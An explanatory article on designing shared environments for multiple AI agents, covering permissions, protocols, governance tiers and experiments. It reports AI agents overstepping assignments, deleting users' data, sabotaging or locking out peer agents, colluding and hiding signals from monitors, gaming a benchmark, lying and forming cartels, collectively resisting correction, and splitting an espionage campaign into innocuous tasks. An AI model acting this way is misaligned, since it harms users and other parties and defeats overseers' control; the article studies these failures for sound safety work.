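# Designing the environment that AI agents share: permissions, protocols, memory, action limits and escalation to humans

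## What an agent's environment is and what can be designed in it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can carry out a task in many steps instead of answering once. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents, and several agents often work on the same files, accounts or markets at once. The outcome depends partly on the models and partly on their environment, meaning what each agent may do, how agents exchange messages, what they store, how fast they may act, and when a person steps in. Engineers can change the environment without retraining a model. The study of such choices goes back to research on robots and distributed software in the 1990s.

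### The loop, the harness and the principal

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a loop of three steps. The model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, and observes the result, which feeds into the next plan. On its own, a model only produces text. The harness is the software that turns this text into actions, such as editing a file or running a command, and turns the outcome back into text for the model. Developers can also build the harness with checkpoints where the agent has to wait for approval. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts.

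An agent's environment is everything outside the model that determines what the agent can see, do, say and store, including the rules that other software enforces on it. Reid and colleagues count the harness as part of the agent. Under this definition it also belongs to the environment, because it lies outside the model and a developer can rewrite it in an afternoon.

Agents can affect one another through the environment without exchanging messages, for instance by reading and writing the same files. This seems to be the usual way they interact inside companies. When Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026, they found few systems of deliberately connected agents, apart from coding tools that launch several agents to work on parts of one job. Different employees' agents interacted through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

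### Two coding agents in one repository

Suppose Ruth and Daniel work on the same program. Its source code is in one repository, a store that keeps every version of every file. Ruth asks her coding agent to fix an error in how the program calculates invoices. Daniel asks his to replace the program's logging library, which records what the program does, everywhere it is used. The file that calculates invoices uses this library, so both tasks require editing that file.

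Ruth's agent edits the calculation and runs the tests. They fail because Daniel's agent has so far replaced only half of the logging calls in the file. The error message doesn't mention a second agent. Restoring the old calls makes the tests pass, so Ruth's agent restores them. Daniel's agent then finds old calls in a file it had finished, and replaces them again. Both agents acted reasonably on the information they had, but they undid each other's work.

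Both agents had permission to write to every file, so Ruth's agent could change lines unrelated to invoices. Narrower permissions would help only a little, since Daniel's task requires access to almost every file and the two tasks overlap in one file. Separate copies of the code would stop the agents from disturbing each other's tests, but would postpone the conflict until someone merged the copies.

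The agents also could not exchange messages. A notice from Daniel's agent, listing the files it was changing and when it expected to finish, would have explained the failing tests. Reid and colleagues favour a fixed set of fields over free prose for such messages, because software can then check whether anything is missing.

Memory matters once the session ends, because the agents lose their working context. Tomorrow's agents could learn from a notes file in the repository that the logging change was deliberate. But if Ruth's agent had mistakenly written there that the new calls were a bug, the file would preserve that mistake too.

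A limit on how often an agent may rewrite the same lines would have stopped the cycle after two or three rounds, and a ban on deleting the repository's history would have kept every round reversible. An escalation rule could have required each agent to stop and ask its principal when it found recent changes it had not made. Such a rule works only if the repository records which agent made which change. It also takes up Ruth and Daniel's attention, and Reid and colleagues describe how repeated requests for approval wear people down until they approve by reflex.

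### Coordination, collision and collusion

Agents coordinate when they fit their actions together so that their tasks can succeed together. They collide when they undo or block one another's work or starve it of resources, with or without intent, as in the invoice file. Collusion is coordination that the agents' principals or the public did not approve, and its mechanics can be identical to those of approved coordination. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) warns that skill at cooperating can be used to exclude outsiders, and that some of the abilities involved are close to those needed for coercion.

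Failed coordination is common. Reid and colleagues cite Cemri and colleagues, who traced roughly a third of the failures they studied in multi-agent systems to agents that withheld information, drifted off the task, did not ask for clarification, or acted against their own stated reasoning. The best field evidence of collusion involves simpler software than language models. Assad and colleagues found that after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36%, although the algorithms had no channel for communicating with one another. The sellers gained at drivers' expense, so a definition of collusion has to mention the public as well as the principals.

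A measure against one of these problems can make another worse. Suppose the agents of two haulage firms keep booking the same loading bay. The port opens a message channel for them to divide the hours, and the double bookings stop. But the agents can now also use it to divide the firms' customers or agree on a price.

Restricting contact between agents can also cause errors. Suppose a company has one agent check another's code and forbids contact between them so that the checker doesn't simply go along with the author. The checker might find an odd-looking line, have no way to ask what it is for, and delete a workaround that the program needed.

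Penalizing collusion may also just lead agents to hide it. Suppose developers train pricing agents against a monitor that reads their messages, so that openly discussing prices lowers an agent's score. Reid and colleagues warn that this gives agents an incentive to collude in other ways, such as matching each other's price changes without exchanging messages, or hiding signals in wording, bid sizes or timing.

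These conflicts are matters of degree. At the port, a message form with fields only for a bay and an hour would let agents make bookings but leave them little room to discuss prices. They could still send signals through the hours they request.

### Rules fixed before the agents start

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, considered how to prevent collisions among mobile robots that share a building but were programmed by different people. One programmer could script all the robots, but would have to revise the script whenever a robot joined or left. Alternatively, each robot could move as it liked and settle conflicts as they arose, by negotiating or by appealing to a central controller. Shoham and Tennenholtz thought that this could overload the controller or force the robots to negotiate at every step. They proposed a middle option, the social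 law, which is a restriction that every programmer accepts in advance. For example, if all robots keep to the right of a path, they avoid head-on collisions without exchanging messages or appealing to a controller.

They worked out how much such laws delay robots on a grid of *n* by *n* cells, where a collision means two robots in one cell. Robots that cannot sense each other still avoid collisions if they all keep moving along one fixed circuit that snakes through every cell. On a grid of 100 by 100, the circuit has 10,000 cells, so a robot may need almost that many moves to reach the cell just behind it.

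Robots that can sense the neighbouring cells can do better. Shoham and Tennenholtz laid one-way roads over the grid, let robots through junctions in order of arrival, and prescribed routes and waiting times in the blocks between the roads. If every robot simply gave way to the one on its right, four robots that arrived at a crossing together would all wait for ever. Under Shoham and Tennenholtz's rules, a trip that takes *t* steps for a robot alone takes about *t* + 2*n* steps at most, provided that there are few robots relative to the size of the grid. So a trip of *n* steps takes up to about three times as long as on an empty grid.

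In Shoham and Tennenholtz's general model, a social law is a list of actions, each paired with the condition under which the law forbids it. The designer marks certain states as important, and a law is "useful" if an agent in any of these states can always find a plan that is certain to take it to any other, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. A stricter law makes the other agents more predictable but leaves the agent fewer moves of its own. The designer therefore has to give each agent enough freedom to reach its goals but, as they put it, "not enough freedom to foil those of others". Finding such a law automatically is NP-complete in general, so no known method does it quickly for every large system. Shoham and Tennenholtz did not think this ruled out the approach, since a designer needs to find the law only once. They also proved that the search becomes tractable when the agents'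 states break down into largely independent components.

In Ruth and Daniel's repository, a rule that only one agent may work at a time is safe but slow, like the snaking circuit. Giving each agent its own directories is more like keeping right. The analogy is imperfect because a robot designer can define every collision in advance, whereas two edits to separate files can each work alone but break the program when combined.

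The proofs hold only if every robot obeys the laws, and Shoham and Tennenholtz left open what happens when some do not. Tennenholtz (1998) later observed that when each agent has a different designer, it may be irrational for an agent to obey some laws.

One answer is to build the rule into the environment, so that it no longer depends on the agents' consent. Weyns, Omicini and Odell (2006), in *Environment as a first class abstraction in multiagent systems*, complained that engineers dealt with the environment ad hoc and gave agents jobs that did not suit them. They wanted to treat the environment as a separate component that "mediates both the interaction among agents and the access to resources". They describe three levels of support. At the lowest, agents handle raw resources directly. The next level hides the details behind simpler commands, and the highest regulates who may use which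 resources and how agents deal with each other. In a code repository, these levels would be the files on disk, the version-control commands, and a server that blocks a merge until the tests pass and the file's owner agrees.

Rules at the highest level can make a forbidden act impossible, or allow it to be detected and penalized afterwards. The environment can also run its own processes. Weyns and colleagues describe ant-inspired systems in which agents leave digital marks that fade over time. Similarly, a file reservation can expire after an hour, so that other agents don't wait indefinitely if the agent holding it crashes. Chan and colleagues later used the term "agent infrastructure" for shared systems of this sort for language-model agents.

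### Who can set the rules

Rules can be enforced in the environment the agents share only if someone has authority over it. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents. The tiers help identify who is in a position to act. Reid and colleagues did not run the same agents under each tier to compare the results.

| Governance tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trusting another agent | Example |
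|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, for every agent | The organisation deployed it | Employees' agents on a private codebase |
| Federated governance | Several organisations by agreement, or a platform whose terms they accept | Its owner is bound by the shared rules | Contributors' agents on an open-source project |
| Open environment | Nobody for the whole; some participants adopt voluntary standards | Verification, or none | A coding agent that calls an unvetted outside service |

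If Ruth and Daniel have the same employer, that employer can change both agents' permissions, message formats, memory, limits and escalation rules, read both sets of logs, and shut both agents down.

If Daniel works for another firm, each firm governs only its own agent. The firms therefore need an agreement about what participants owe each other, as well as common systems for messages, identity and logging. The agents may misread messages even in a fixed format, because the two firms can attach different meanings to a field such as "deadline" or "authorised". Once data or a commitment has passed to the other firm, neither firm can recall or cancel it alone. Their interests may also diverge, and Reid and colleagues place collusion between pricing agents in a marketplace at this tier. They use "organisation" for groups as small as a team, so two departments of one company may be in the same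 position.

In an open environment, a firm controls its own agent and little else. It can give the agent few tools and a narrow task, and treat every other party as a possible attacker. Or it can adopt voluntary standards and let the agent deal only with parties that verifiably follow them, which Reid and colleagues call polycentric governance. They consider the registries and reputation systems needed for this largely immature.

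Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation moves between tiers through its own decisions about deployment, regardless of what its agents can do. One of their warnings qualifies this. A firm may build a help desk for human customers and believe that it governs the whole system. If a customer then sends an agent instead, the firm is dealing with an agent it does not govern, though it never decided to.

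*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' official summary of the report, makes the bolder claim that the available controls, and who can act on them, depend "entirely" on how much governance the agents share, and not on their architecture, task or scale. This is close to true by definition of who has authority to act, but it goes too far about which controls exist, since Reid and colleagues themselves list using a less capable model as one way to keep agents from copying themselves beyond anyone's control.

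## Does the environment decide whether agents are safe together?

Developers mostly try to make agents safe by training the model, for example to refuse harmful requests. Some researchers argue that this is not enough when agents share an environment, and that safety then depends on how people design that environment. They reason that well-behaved agents can still behave badly as a group, that changing the rules changes the group's behavior even when the models stay the same, and that someone is in a position to set and enforce those rules.

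*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) illustrates the argument with a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on come home with the only catch, so fewer captains may turn back next time. Bariach and Law expect agents to face similar choices without a harbourmaster, fines or reputations to restrain them. An "unruly swarm" is their term for a population of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody could foresee from each agent's alignment. They want developers to invest as seriously in the conditions and incentives between agents as in aligning each agent. They still call training essential and do not think the environment can replace it.

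### Well-behaved agents in a badly behaved group

The fishing boats show bad conduct being rewarded, since ten captains ignored the warning from the start. To show that good agents can form a bad group, we need cases in which no member misbehaves. Such cases are clearly possible in logic. As Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, "alignment of parts does not entail alignment of the whole". Ruth's and Daniel's agents, for example, undid each other's work although each acted reasonably. But the paper is conceptual and leaves experiments for later, so it doesn't measure how often this happens.

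In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) argues that many safety properties do not compose, meaning that a group may lack a property that every member has, or have one that no member has. His clearest example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group used Anthropic's model Claude to split the campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. An agent that would refuse to plan a break-in may still perform one step of it if that step looks like routine work.

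Another of Anderson's examples is weaker evidence. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face and coordinated through a hidden message board. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. But OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test and used models with weakened refusals. Anderson also thinks the agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The group may therefore have worsened the bad behaviour rather than caused it.

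An agent is corrigible if it is willing to let people correct it or switch it off. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) showed formally that agents which are each corrigible alone can become incorrigible as a group once they act strategically towards one another. This happens under certain conditions, and it is still unclear how common those conditions are.

The best experimental evidence comes from Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. Ten tasks asked for a business proposal and were modelled on conduct that a US regulator had alleged to be unlawful. One asked how a regional bank could increase its profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were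 to write software, such as a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis when treatment costs eight times as much as discharge. In the consultancy teams, managers, specialists and interns worked together by email.

The teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics, which Shen and colleagues measured by how closely the proposals followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on an ethics scale from 1 to 7. Part of this gap was due to single agents refusing more tasks, since refusals received full marks, but a gap of 2.27 points remained when refusals were excluded. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, also found the gap.

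The gap seems to have two causes. Agents that worked on a narrow part of the problem lost sight of ethical limits on the whole problem, and when one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and finished the proposal without it. Adding reviewers was not enough to close the gap. Shen and colleagues designed the tasks to set profit against ethics, and they do not claim that every model shows the effect. But the model was the same in both conditions, so its training alone cannot explain the difference.

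### Changing one rule and nothing else

A team differs from a single agent in many ways, but Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, changed only the rule for who bears the loss when a group fails at a joint task. A company might, for instance, cut off the agent with the smallest remaining computing budget whenever a team misses a deadline. In Chen's game, the agent that bears the loss is permanently eliminated.

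Suppose three agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and must pay a total of 10 units into a common fund within three rounds. As soon as the fund reaches 10, the game ends and every remaining agent survives. If the fund is short after a round, the rule determines which agent, if any, must leave. If it is still short after the last round, none of the remaining agents survive. The standard prompt told each agent to survive and become the richest.

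The agents with 5 and 6 units could pay the 10 in round one, and all three would survive. Suppose, though, that the poorest agent has to leave after a failed round. If nobody pays in round one, the agent with 1 unit goes, and its single unit is far too little to prevent this. The other two still hold 11, so they can pay the 10 in a later round. Waiting saves them no money, but it is safer than paying first. If the agent with 5 units paid all of them while the others held back, it would have nothing left and would be the poorest. Chen calls it exploitation when the group loses an agent because of its rank although the survivors could have met the target.

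Chen compared this rule with four others that differ in who is removed after a failed round: nobody until the end, a random agent, an agent chosen by vote, or the richest agent. Each creates a different bad incentive. If nobody is removed before the end, agents can wait for others to pay. If the choice is random, paying does not lower an agent's own chance of being chosen. A vote encourages agents to keep their units as bargaining power. If the richest agent is removed, agents pay just enough to make someone else the richest, and the group loses the money it most needs.

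The agents always held 12 units in total. Chen tried all 19 whole-number splits of these units and every target from 1 to 12, which makes 228 contexts. Seven populations, each made up of copies of one model, played every context under all five rules, for 33,924 games. The prompts differed only in the clause that stated the rule. The table gives the average percentage of agents that each population lost.

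| Model | Nobody until the end | Random agent | Agent chosen by vote | Poorest agent | Richest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 18 | 35 | 19 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 |

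Within each row, the best and worst rules are 22 to 58 percentage points apart. Only the rule changed, so it caused the difference.

Chen then tested the effect of the sentence that names who bears the loss, using only GPT-5.1 in 17 contexts. In single-round games, the poorest agent was eliminated in 81% of cases when the prompt named it as the one to go. When Chen deleted the sentence but kept the rule in force, that figure fell to 22%, and average payments rose from 29% to 129% of the target. Chen concludes that naming the agent causes the targeting, since the payoffs were identical. The test shows that one sentence in a prompt can greatly change the outcome, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of naming from that of the payoffs. An agent that doesn't know who will be eliminated also can't work out that it is safe to pay less.

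The game has only three agents, they cannot talk to one another, and the only possible loss is elimination. The effects may therefore be much larger or smaller in a code repository or a market.

### Rules that nobody enforces

Chen's software carried out the rules, and the agents had no way around them. A rule that exists only as an instruction is weaker. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that sold goods, shared computing time or passed work along a chain. Warnings against collusion or unfairness were often not enough to keep the agents from settling into exploitative strategies when these paid off and nothing in the environment prevented them. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that agents in its tests broke contracts with each other when it was convenient, and concludes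 that compliance will need real institutional incentives.

An employer can provide such incentives on its own systems, but the third premise is much less likely to hold between firms, especially in open environments. Bariach and Law recall the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought people could escape constant strife by giving up some freedoms to a sovereign. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, instead expects a few platforms to act as separate sovereigns, each governing its own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes a "governance graph" of norms, sanctions and enforcement roles, but this also needs someone with the power to impose it. This is a serious gap in the argument, because the fishing boats were in open water, where it is hardest to sustain good conduct or find an enforcer.

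### The safest rule depends on the model

The columns of Chen's table are evidence against the idea that the environment decides the outcome. When the agents voted, GPT-4.1 nano lost 8% of its agents and GPT-5.1 lost 76%. Across the five rules, the gap between the best and worst model ranged from 31 to 68 percentage points, so in this game the choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of rule. No rule was safest for every model. Making the richest agent leave worked best for Gemini 3 Pro and worst for four of the other models.

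Chen recommends testing a rule with the models that will work under it, and repeating the test whenever the models, resources or prompts change. Some findings held for all seven models. Making the poorest agent leave was not the clear best choice in any of the 228 contexts, and it removed the poorest agent in 30% to 87% of games. A designer could reasonably avoid that rule without knowing the model. Choosing a good rule requires more knowledge, which an employer can get by testing its own agents, but the operator of an open marketplace may not know which models have joined.

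Hiding the rule doesn't solve the problem for long either. In three-round games, deleting the sentence that named the poorest agent only reduced that agent's losses from 87% to 65% of games. The agents saw who left after the first failed round, and in 65% of the reasoning Chen examined afterwards, they explicitly inferred whom the rule targeted.

This objection applies more to secrecy than to environment design, because a designer can replace the rule instead of hiding it. If the agent is chosen at random, there is no target to discover. For each model, random choice was clearly the worst rule in at most five contexts. But GPT-5.1 still lost 40% of its agents under random choice, often after reasoning that paying would not reduce its own risk.

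### Three agents and one backend

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test of how different models behave in the same environment. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to translate the same program's backend, the part that runs on a server, from Python, each into a different language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. Each episode lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

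With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, protected their own, and in many runs one agent locked the others out. In 98% of runs with Mythos 5, the agents eventually reached a truce, often after recognising that the others simply had conflicting instructions. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or did not end at all. In successful truces, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in.

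The environment was the same for every model, so it cannot explain why Mythos 5 agents made peace and the older ones did not. It can partly explain why they all fought, because the agents had enough control over the shared server to lock one another out. Narrower permissions would have made that impossible, whatever the agents' dispositions. A notice at the start that two other agents had conflicting instructions might also have prevented the suspicion. Anthropic did not vary these conditions, so the experiment shows the model's effect in one permissive environment, but not how much a better environment would have helped.

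A truce can also be a bad result for the principals. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to let a performance test decide the language. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The losers then gave up what their users had asked for. No principal had approved this, so a peaceful settlement can come close to collusion. When three people each want the same backend in a different language, someone has to choose, and neither a kinder model nor tighter permissions can make that choice.

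In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of up to 80 agents built a computer game together. Some groups had set roles and others had a chief executive that assigned the work. This made little difference, while the choice of model made a large one. Older models often left conflicting changes unmerged, while newer ones merged most of theirs. But the roles were only instructions in a prompt, so the comparison provides little evidence about rules that software enforces.

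Anthropic concludes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level" and calls for new environments and social systems for agents. Its results only partly support this conclusion, since newer models reached far more truces in the same environment.

### The case for prosocial agents

Training can also make agents treat one another worse. Anderson reports that Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic traced this behaviour to business training and to training that made Claude resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. If training can shift behaviour this much, developers could try to train agents to care about one another's results.

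In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (2026), Huang, Tharas and colleagues argue that they have to. Mechanism design is the theory of writing rules under which self-interested parties produce a good joint result. Such rules can respond only to what someone can observe and verify. Suppose two firms' agents build software together under a contract, and the firms can verify whether each agent delivers its part but not how carefully it worked. If both agents are careful, each earns 4. If both are careless, each earns 2. If only one is careless, it earns 5 and the careful one earns 1. Each agent earns more by being careless whatever the other does, so two self-interested agents will both be careless and earn 2 each instead of 4.

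In their model, a prosocial agent *i* chooses its actions to maximise *u*ᵢ + λ*W*, where *u*ᵢ is its own payoff, *W* is the total payoff of all agents and λ is the weight it gives to that total. If the other agent is careful, being careful is worth 4 + 8λ and being careless 5 + 6λ. If the other agent is careless, the values are 1 + 6λ and 2 + 4λ. In both cases, being careful is better when λ exceeds one half. The contract stays the same, but the agent now counts the harm its carelessness does to the other agent.

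Huang, Tharas and colleagues generalise this by sorting possible situations into cells, where a mechanism must apply the same rule to every situation in a cell because it cannot tell them apart. They assume that, under any available mechanism, some situations with a real chance of occurring have no best joint outcome that is also a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which no agent would gain by changing only its own action. Under this assumption, they prove that self-interested agents fall short of the best possible total on average under every available mechanism.

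The theorem follows from the assumption in a short step, so the main question is how often the assumption holds. Huang, Tharas and colleagues accept that the assumption fails if a contract can cover everything relevant, or if unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome, but they consider complete contracts unrealistic. In their May 2026 text they wrote that "no realistic mechanism" could remove the loss, while the abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* on the ICML website has the weaker "no common mechanism".

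The researchers tested the idea on five models, prompting agents to maximise either their own payoff or the group's. In a prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort, selfish agents under software-enforced contracts scored on average 39 out of 100 on joint welfare, and prosocial agents almost 100. Without hidden effort, the gap shrank from about 60 points to 16, as the theory predicts, and was not statistically significant.

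But in the same experiment, agents that received neither instruction scored 9 without a contract, 87 with an enforced contract and 89 with an unenforced one. So for models without either instruction, contracts brought most of the improvement, even though they could not govern hidden effort. The large gap was between agents that the researchers had told to be selfish and agents they had told to be generous.

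Contracts did worse when agents fished from a shared pond over several months. Prosocial groups gained about 120 units more than selfish ones, while unenforced agreements added only about 30. Enforced contracts did not raise the total, partly because the agents set catch limits far below what the pond could sustain and rarely revised them. A competent designer could have set a better limit when the fish regrew at a known rate, so the failure had more to do with how well the agents drafted rules than with what rules can achieve.

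It is also unclear who would make agents prosocial. Without instructions, four of the five models behaved almost as if λ were zero. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* also reports that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, and that prosocial prompts help only when developers and users choose to use them. It therefore favours mechanisms that make cooperation rational for self-interested agents. A firm has little reason to send a generous agent into a market where others will exploit it, and Huang, Tharas and colleagues concede that a single selfish agent can make cooperation collapse. They suggest that agents could inspect one another's code before working together, though a trustworthy way to do that would itself be part of the environment.

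Prosocial agents also need the right idea of whose welfare counts. The total *W* covers only the agents in the game, so petrol sellers' agents that maximised it would form a cartel. A general readiness to follow other agents can be dangerous too. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training models to work as subagents, which take their tasks from another agent, is part of the reason its agents deferred to one another in the attack on Hugging Face.

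## Permissions and assignments

Agents on shared systems usually have more permissions than their tasks require, and they often come into conflict when they use the extra ones. For example, when Anthropic assigned three agents to translate one backend, the server allowed them to lock one another out, although no user had asked for that.

### Two sets of actions

An agent's permissions are the actions the system will not stop it from taking. Its assignment is the subset of those actions that someone has told it to use for its task. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) defines a violation as a permitted action outside the assignment that changes the state of something. For example, if the system lets an agent read and delete a file that belongs to another agent's task, reading the file is not a violation, but deleting it is.

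Access-control software enforces *P*. *D* is usually only written down somewhere, such as in a ticket, a rota or a prompt. Kanchi compares an agent that oversteps *D* to an engineer who has access to the company's servers and restarts another team's service without being asked. The software allows the restart, but the engineer has still caused an incident.

Ruth's agent went outside its assignment, the invoice calculation, when it restored the old logging calls, even though they were in a file it had to edit. A list of files would therefore have been too coarse to describe what Ruth wanted.

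### Least privilege

The obvious remedy is to shrink *P* until it equals *D*. *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (Saltzer, 1973), a memo about an early shared operating system, credits the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) made it one of eight design principles, stating that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reprints the page for students of computer security.

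Saltzer and Schroeder recommended least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it minimizes the number of possible interactions among privileged programs, which makes unintended ones less likely. This second reason applies directly to agents that share a system. If Ruth's agent cannot change logging calls, it cannot undo Daniel's work on them.

Most organisations instead grant permissions by role. A role such as "project maintainer" covers everything its holder might need and rarely changes, while assignments can change every hour. For example, an account used for software releases may be able to cancel any job in the project, even when today's ticket concerns only one release. Matching permissions to assignments would mean rewriting the access rules for every ticket, so companies rely on reviews, rotas and courtesy to keep people within their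 assignments.

### How often agents leave their assignment

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested whether agents stay within an assignment that no software enforces. They collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and built 286 tasks from them, all of which could be completed without overstepping. In one scenario they describe, a user asks which emails she could delete, and the agent deletes some itself. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models. The rate in everyday use may well be lower, since the researchers modelled the tasks on known failures.

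Setting the models to reason for longer made almost no difference to how often they overstepped. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. The agents decided for themselves whether to ask, so those that asked may already have been more cautious.

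Agents also tend to choose broader tools than they need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models three narrow and three broad tools in each of 544 scenarios, and any of the six tools was sufficient. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 used a broad tool in fewer than 10% of scenarios, but Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. Models chose broad tools more often when the narrow ones failed temporarily, for example because of connection errors. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 35 it did so after trying two narrow ones. This could be especially a problem on shared systems, where one agent's unfinished work often looks like an error to another.

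### Two agents with one role

Kanchi ran two simulations that, unlike those experiments, set agents against each other. In the first, two copies of the same model each prepare a software release. Each agent is responsible for one pipeline, a sequence of automated jobs that build and test a program, and must complete it by round 12. The pipelines compete for a limited pool of machines. Each agent's role lets it cancel or restart either pipeline, but its written assignment covers only its own pipeline. An agent that plays perfectly can finish by round 9 or 10 without cancelling or restarting the other pipeline.

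If agent *i* scores *S*ᵢ and the other scores *S*ⱼ, agent *i*'s reward is

*R*ᵢ = (1 − λ)*S*ᵢ + λ(50 + (*S*ᵢ − *S*ⱼ)/2).

The agent's reward depends only on its own score when λ is 0, and only on the difference between the two scores when λ is 1. Suppose λ is 1 and an agent expects to score 0 while the other is on course to score 100. Its reward will be 50 − 50 = 0. If it cancels one of the other agent's jobs, so that both score 0, its reward rises to 50. The agent therefore has an incentive to sabotage the other, even though nobody has told it to interfere.

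In the main experiment, Kanchi varied three things independently: whether the reward was competitive, whether the prompt listed actions on the other agent's pipeline as options, and whether it stated those actions' payoff. Kanchi kept the tools, permissions and task the same, and ran 52 episodes of each of the eight combinations for three of the study's eight models, chosen because their reasoning was readable. The table shows the number of episodes, out of 52, in which an agent crossed into the other's pipeline.

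| Reward | Actions on the other pipeline | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Not listed, with or without payoff | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed, no payoff | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed with payoff | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Not listed, with or without payoff | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | Listed, no payoff | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed with payoff | 18 | 52 | 48 |

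In this simulation, no agent crossed unless the prompt listed the option, even though the tool was available in every episode. When the reward was competitive and the option was listed, all three models crossed more often if the payoff was stated. Without a stated payoff, competition had a statistically clear effect only on Sonnet 4.5. The agents mentioned the reward formula or their relative standing in their reasoning for 347 of the 396 crossings.

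The zeros are slightly less reliable than they look. GLM-5 returned no text in about a third of its calls in two of the unlisted conditions, so its results there may partly reflect a failure to act at all. In a smaller test in the second simulation, GLM-5 crossed in one of ten episodes without the option being listed, although Kanchi reports that no model did. The agent that started behind also did not finish its own release in any of 1,247 episodes, so the experiment shows what agents do when they are losing, but cannot show that they gave up a realistic chance of winning fairly.

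### Menus and tool lists

The options listed in an agent's prompt can determine whether it interferes with another agent. Kanchi notes that a framework may list every resource by default. Developers could instead list actions only for the agent's own resources and show the status of other resources as information. They could also avoid rewarding agents for beating one another. These changes take little work and don't alter permissions.

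Someone who controls the list of an agent's options can also use it to cause harm unnoticed. An employee can add another team's pipeline to the list, with the payoff shown beside it, and defend the change as a performance improvement. If the agent then cancels the other team's job, the log records the agent's action, so the model looks responsible.

Leaving an option off an agent's list does not block the agent from using it. Saltzer and Schroeder held that protection should not depend on the ignorance of potential attackers, and Chen's agents soon worked out a rule that their prompt did not reveal. An agent could learn the name of another pipeline from a log or a message. Kanchi did not test whether agents that found the option by themselves would use it.

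The user's request can also introduce a forbidden option. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave agents a payment tool and a limit of $1,000 per transfer, then asked for larger transfers. Llama 3.1 attempted or made forbidden transfers in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the researchers framed the request. Without the tool, it never advised breaking the rule. The study compares advice with actions and covers two older models, but it suggests that giving an agent fewer options helps little when the request itself names the forbidden action.

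### Newer models that declined

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did not cross in any of Kanchi's 100 episodes with them, but some of those episodes left the option off the list, and other models rarely crossed in that condition either. The closest comparison is the second simulation with the payoff stated, where Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each crossed in 9 of 10 episodes and the two newer models each crossed in 0 of 10. With only ten episodes per model, the true rate for each newer model could plausibly be as high as about 26%.

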